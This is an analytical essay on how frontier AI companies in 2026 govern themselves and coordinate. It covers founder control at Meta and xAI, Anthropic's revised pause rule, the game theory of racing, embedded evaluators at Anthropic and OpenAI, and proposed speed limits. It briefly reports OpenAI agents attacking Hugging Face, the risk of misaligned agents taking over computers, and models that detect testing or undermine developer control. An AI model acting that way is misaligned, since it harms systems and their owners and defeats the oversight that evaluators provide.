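SpaceX also disclosed that it had faced investigations and lawsuits over what its AI systems produce. It conceded that it might not find every failure before it happened.

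The table compares these decisions with xAI's change of legal status.

| Decision | How quickly it came | Who is known to have taken part | Who could have reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI ends its public benefit status | In the year after its incorporation | Nobody named | Musk |
| Meta delays the Muse agent | Date of first proposal unknown; the delay lasted about five months | Zuckerberg and Shah defended it publicly; no outside adviser named | Zuckerberg, or directors he can replace |
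| Meta restricts Muse Spark | Time taken to decide unknown; announced in April 2026 | Nobody named | Zuckerberg, or directors he can replace |
| xAI uses gas turbines in Southaven | Unknown | Permit authorities; nobody at xAI named | Musk, a court or the permit authorities |

### Does single control avoid deadlock and fix responsibility?

A company with one veto holder cannot deadlock in Tsebelis's sense, because any change the founder prefers to the status quo goes through. Meta held back its main new AI product for five months and stopped publishing the weights of its best model without bargaining with an investor or a partner, while OpenAI and Microsoft needed many months to agree on new terms. But the public record does not show how long Zuckerberg or Musk took to decide, and a single decision-maker can hesitate too. OpenAI's chief executive can also hold back a model without anyone's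 consent, so a company can avoid bargaining over a release without giving one person most of the votes.

Single control does make it clear who had the final say. On 15 September Zuckerberg wrote of the Muse delay, "We just did it as part of our day-to-day work", in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026). If he takes credit for the delay, it is hard for him to deny responsibility for the launch. But other people still decide many details. A relatively junior employee may have chosen the default setting that let Muse read Android notifications, and Zuckerberg may never have heard of it.

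Zuckerberg also doesn't bear most of the cost of his decisions. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, The Straits Times reported. He owns 13 per cent of the stock, so he would bear about $2.3 billion if Meta paid the full amount. The other shareholders would bear the remaining $15.7 billion, though even together they could not have outvoted him.

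When one person controls a company, its promises are also less credible. In the same post, Zuckerberg said Meta had committed the "significant majority" of its computing power to serving people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself. He may mean it, but nobody inside Meta could stop him from changing his mind. Musk's xAI made a formal commitment to the public in 2023 and dropped it the next year. OpenAI's leaders would find it harder to abandon the terms they agreed with two attorneys general.

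### Does it remove a useful check?

An invented example shows what a second veto holder could add. Suppose a reviewer stops 60 per cent of seriously flawed products but also wrongly stops 20 per cent of sound ones. With one reviewer, 40 per cent of the flawed products reach the public. If two reviewers must both approve and they judge independently, only 16 per cent of the flawed products reach the public, but the company holds back 36 per cent of its sound ones.

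A second reviewer might have helped with the Muse launch, because employees had found serious flaws before most customers could use the product. A head of security with a veto could have kept it off the market until Meta fixed the flaws. But Zuckerberg could dismiss that person, so the veto would have little effect unless someone he did not control protected it.

Zuckerberg did not ask rivals to slow down with him. He argues that companies already have good reasons to be careful, because people won't want agents that fail to do what they ask and companies face significant liability if their models cause harm. Muse's downloads are weak evidence against the first argument, since most users probably had not heard about the problems. The second argument depends on how well outsiders can hold the company to account.

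Corpgov's *Meta AGM Results* lists 10 shareholder proposals at Meta's May 2026 meeting, all of which failed. Zuckerberg had about 66 per cent of the votes present. If he opposed every proposal, the other shareholders' support was roughly as follows.

| Proposal | Share of all votes | Approximate share of other shareholders' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Give every share one vote | 26.5% | 78% |
| Report results by share class | 20.1% | 59% |
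| Oversee the use of data in AI | 10.2% | 30% |
| Child safety and executive pay | 3.4% | 10% |

Zuckerberg's votes defeated the first two proposals against the wishes of most other shareholders. The two about AI data and child safety would have failed even without his votes. Investors who opposed them may still have taken the concerns seriously but disliked the wording or thought management was already dealing with the problem. Still, equal voting rights alone would not have made Meta's shareholders a strong check on safety. Even if the equal voting proposal had passed, it would not have bound the board, because PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta* only asked directors to phase out the extra votes, preferably within seven years.

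Support can also change quickly. In 2025 a proposal about hate content won more than 46 per cent of the votes of shareholders other than Zuckerberg, according to its supporters' calculation, published by ICCR (2026). In 2026 a proposal on antisemitism and hate won about a fifth.

Meta agreed to the child-safety payment three months after the meeting at which the child-safety proposal won 3.4 per cent of the vote. The company had resisted shareholder activists for years, and people outside it eventually made it pay when its own investors could not or would not. The payment came long after parents and investors had first complained. If a company released the weights of a dangerous model, a payment years later could compensate people and discourage the next mistake, but it could not get the weights back.

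## Rival developers negotiate over slowing down, 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic weakened the main promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under version 3.0, it will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Whether the new promise applies therefore depends on what rivals have built, although Anthropic could have kept the old one without anyone else's cooperation.

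Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would carry on and set the pace, while it lost the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Critics replied that a promise with such a condition may never take effect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Even a real lead would allow only a short pause. A company that is three months ahead and stops while its rival continues at the same speed loses its lead after three months, and could then resume whether or not its safeguards were ready. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blogger recalled that in June he had described another Anthropic pledge, to slow down if every rival did the same, as one "that never has to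 be kept".

### Two kinds of race

Anthropic's argument depends on a company being willing to slow down if its rivals did too, which is true in some races but not others. In the table, two companies each choose whether to slow down or continue. Higher numbers are better for the company choosing, and the same numbers apply to its rival.

| This company | Its rival | Race for advantage | Race from distrust |
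|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | Slows down | 3 | 4 |
| Continues | Slows down | 4 | 3 |
| Continues | Continues | 2 | 2 |
| Slows down | Continues | 1 | 1 |

In the race for advantage, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by continuing whatever its rival does (4 rather than 3 if the rival slows down, 2 rather than 1 if it continues). Both companies therefore continue and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both slowed down. In the race from distrust, or stag hunt, a company would rather slow down if its rival does (4 rather than 3), and continues only because it fears being the only one to slow down.

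Let *p* be the probability that the rival slows down. In the race from distrust, slowing down is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) on average and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing down is better when *p* is above one half. A company that thinks its rival is 40 per cent likely to slow down will continue, because continuing is worth 2.4 and slowing down is worth 2.2. If inspectors raise its confidence to 90 per cent, slowing down is worth 3.7 and continuing is worth 2.9.

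In the race for advantage, continuing is worth exactly 1 more than stopping at every value of *p*, so a company would carry on even if it knew for certain that its rival had stopped. To change its choice, someone would have to reduce the payoff from continuing by more than 1, for example with a fine. Inspectors could help enforce the fine, but their reports alone would not change the company's choice.

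Companies that choose every few months whether to slow down can also threaten to resume as soon as a rival does. That threat is a much weaker deterrent if breaking the agreement once could secure a lasting lead, as it might if AI systems start to design their own successors.

### From a staff letter to the White House

In July 2026 a letter from AI company staff, "Pacing the Frontier", gave the campaign for a slowdown its name. The same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for common safety standards and closer cooperation between governments and AI companies, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control calls for slowdowns*. When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, Christiano also wrote that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international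 coordination. But he thought developers could do a great deal on their own, including slowing down and sharing evidence about their safeguards.

On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, citing Bloomberg, that Altman had used a recent staff meeting to raise the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Slowing research might have freed chips for paying customers, so a pause may have hurt OpenAI less then than at other times. OpenAI had already written in *Our principles* that it expected periods of working with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further.

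The next day, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones, but he wrote that an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk.

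Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, without waiting for anyone else.

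Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match that commitment. Three days later Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse agent.

On 29 September Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Its commitments concern oversight rather than the speed of development, which may help explain why Meta could sign despite Zuckerberg's doubts.

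### What the outside evaluators can see

Outside testers used to examine models mostly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do damage while only the developer's staff are using it. Much of the danger depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted long before any test of a finished model could have caught them.

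Anthropic was the first to let outside evaluators work inside the company. On 15 October it announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities and risks of AI models, office space, company computers and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can ask for limited redactions of information such as customer data and model architecture details, but it cannot veto a report, as Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

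Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess.

METR soon published findings that Anthropic's critics could use. After reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it attributed much of the gain to help from AI. The publication is good evidence that the arrangement lets outsiders report unwelcome facts, though it does not give METR the power to make Anthropic act on them.

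OpenAI's programme began on 16 November and is narrower. It signed agreements with four organisations, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans to test the company's monitoring.
- Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
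- Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

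The limits on talking to employees may matter most. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She and others told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them, if OpenAI has not approved that employee in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such programmes, that evaluators may ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

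Suppose an approved researcher tells Apollo that her team ignored a serious alert. Apollo can publish this if it finds independent evidence, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is embarrassing.

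Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its paper on the 
programme, describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. That right makes the programme more useful than its narrow access suggests, because readers will at least know what Apollo could not examine. Still, "employee-like access" fairly describes what METR has at Anthropic, but not what any evaluator has at OpenAI. OpenAI linked its programme to the White House accord, whose looser terms it probably meets.

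### The prospectus and the proposals of 30 November

Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, read Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October as saying that the company would slow down more widely only if the rest of the industry did too. But among the risks to investors, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently decided to postpone training a new model by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic was willing to delay briefly on its own but not to keep developing more slowly than its rivals.

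On 30 November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data) from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if safety and security had not improved enough by January. Smaller research projects were continuing. Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

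Amodei called the delay substantial. If METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed on well-specified tasks is right, six weeks of work now produces roughly as much improvement as 12 weeks did a year ago. But six weeks is less than a quarter of the time that often separates American models from Chinese ones.

He also asked for a law with five parts. Developers at or near the frontier would have to assess a new model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block dangerous ones. These developers would also have to admit embedded evaluators. The government could also stop a company from training or deploying a model above a given level of capability until its safeguards matched that level.

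The remaining part is a speed limit that would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve the next one, so that people had time to study it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, with exemptions for safety and security research.

If a developer needed 90 days to build each model and could not begin the next until the wait ended, it would produce about four models a year with no wait, three and a half with a 14-day wait, and two to two and a half with a 60- to 90-day wait. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could start on the next model with help from an older one.

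OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Altman and Brockman called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and said developers could raise these limits as safeguards improved. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. The first test would be whether people could reliably monitor the model's behaviour, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future, and asked other developers to make the same commitment.

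Like Pachocki on 22 November, they suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure that is lower when a model predicts text better. If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, about as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words.

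Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is easier to compare across companies than promises to be careful, because an outsider could run every company's model on the same unpublished text. But two models with the same perplexity may pose very different risks, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI proposed using perplexity alongside other tests. It also published figures for its own models, though it regards them as commercially sensitive, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

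### The promises in early December 2026

By early December no two developers had publicly agreed to slow down together. What existed was a set of separate promises.

| Promise | Does it depend on rivals? | Who checks it | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revised pause rule (February) | Yes, on Anthropic's lead | Anthropic judges its own lead | No announced pause under it |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators (September) | No | METR, which can publish | Began in October |
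| Altman's pledge to match them (September) | No, though he made it in response to Anthropic | Four organisations, each with a limited task | Partly carried out since November |
| White House accord (September) | No stated condition | External auditors; no legal enforcement | Anthropic and OpenAI have announced evaluators |
| Anthropic's training delay (November) | No | Anthropic decides when to resume | In progress until at least January |
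| Anthropic's 14-day wait (November) | No | Anthropic | On trial |
| Anthropic's 60–90 day wait (November) | Yes, it needs a law for all frontier developers | A government agency | Proposed |
| OpenAI's capability limits (November) | Yes, they need a common standard | No checker named | Proposed, with perplexity figures published |

The promises that companies have begun to carry out mostly concern access and short delays. The promises that would slow the whole industry for a long time all depend on someone other than the company that made them.

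### Checking a rival's word

The Tech Trenches blogger pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November training date or would see the day training began. He accepted that something had probably moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But he objected that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic also decides whether a project counts as capabilities research or as safety research, which it exempts from the 14-day wait.

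METR's team could probably check both claims. A company's own risk assessors need records such as training schedules and logs of how staff used a new model, and the published list of permitted redactions does not obviously cover the date training began. A January report confirming that date would be more useful than another essay.

Checking OpenAI would be harder. METR works at both companies, but its first assessment at OpenAI covers only one large training run, so METR might not be able to tell whether OpenAI had started another. To reassure Anthropic that OpenAI had slowed down, an evaluator would need to see all of OpenAI's large runs and be free to say publicly that none was breaking the agreement.

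### Competition law

Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two companies agree to delay products or make them less capable, they may be limiting output as a cartel does, even if their motive is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, who had argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings.

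The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. An agreement to admit evaluators would take little away from customers. If the companies agreed on a safety test that every model must pass, a court would probably weigh the test's benefits against the loss of competition. An agreement not to train a model above a certain capability before next June would be the hardest to defend, but it would also do the most to slow the race.

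Each company can legally slow down alone, as Anthropic and OpenAI both have, and rivals can generally lobby together for a law. That gives both companies a reason to publish proposals instead of negotiating a private deal. Encouragement from the White House would not protect them sufficiently, because customers could still sue. Congress could solve the problem by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law or by imposing the same limit on everyone.

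### Developers outside the talks

Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He estimates that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. That is a difficulty for his own plan, because if American developers reached dangerous capabilities a year later than otherwise and Chinese developers did not slow down, even a 12-month lead would be gone.

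He wants to preserve the American lead by keeping restrictions on exports to China while seeking an agreement on safety. If those restrictions slowed Chinese developers by six months over the same period, American developers could take a year and still be up to six months ahead. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which might help in an emergency but does not limit how fast either side develops AI.

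Competition between US companies and competition with China can both prevent a slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI may each be willing to stop if the other does, but still refuse because they think a Chinese developer would continue regardless. Inspections in San Francisco cannot remove that concern.

### Opposition in government

A law could solve the legal problem and bind companies that do not want to slow down, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and Republicans in Congress have largely followed him. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their leaders have called for a bill on the dangers of AI, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Trump could still veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

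Supporters of regulation also disagree about how far it should go. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently, and that some safety experts think Amodei's proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances. In Tsebelis's terms, Trump and the supporters of a ban may be so far apart that no bill could satisfy both. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one, so they could still act if Congress did nothing more.

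### Who gains from common rules

Rules can protect companies that are already large. If evaluators, secure computers and risk reports cost $50 million a year, OpenAI would spend about 0.1 per cent of its $50 billion annualised revenue on them, while a newcomer with revenue of $100 million would spend half. Amodei's proposal reduces this danger by covering only developers at or near the frontier, but a newcomer would still face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

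The two main proposals would affect the leading developer differently. A waiting period after each model delays every developer by about the same time, so whoever is ahead tends to stay ahead. A fixed limit on capability stops the leader first and lets others catch up. A company that expected to lead might therefore prefer Amodei's waiting period, while one that had fallen behind might prefer OpenAI's limit. However, Amodei also wants capability thresholds, and OpenAI would raise its limits over time, so neither proposal is purely a waiting period or a fixed limit.

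### Safety or salesmanship

The Tech Trenches blogger thinks the slowdown is largely marketing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models ten days before listing its shares, so the products customers were paying for arrived on schedule. It announced its delay 11 days after the listing.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the second essay, a gain of $14.57 a share. That made each founder roughly $3.5 billion richer on paper, though most of it is pledged to charity. The essay may not have caused most of the rise, because the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy. Amodei had also written that Claude was helping Anthropic replace other companies' software, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day.

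Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead. In October he wrote that it had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead. OpenAI also says it lost ground because of its September pause. Neither company has published figures that would let outsiders check how much it gave up.

He also argues that careful behaviour spreads because it is attractive. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Altman's pledge, made on the day of the first essay, is a good example of this "Race to the Top", though OpenAI adopted a weaker version. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also pulls its rivals into a faster race for capability,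 and that the standard they are racing to match is still far too low.

A company can slow down out of both self-interest and sincerity. If recruits, customers and investors reward a careful company, slowing down alone may be worth more than the 1 in the table. Once it is worth more than 2, a company will slow down even if its rival continues, without an agreement or inspector. That could explain why Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted delays of a few weeks. A six-month delay would be a much harder test, because customers would have time to move to a better model.
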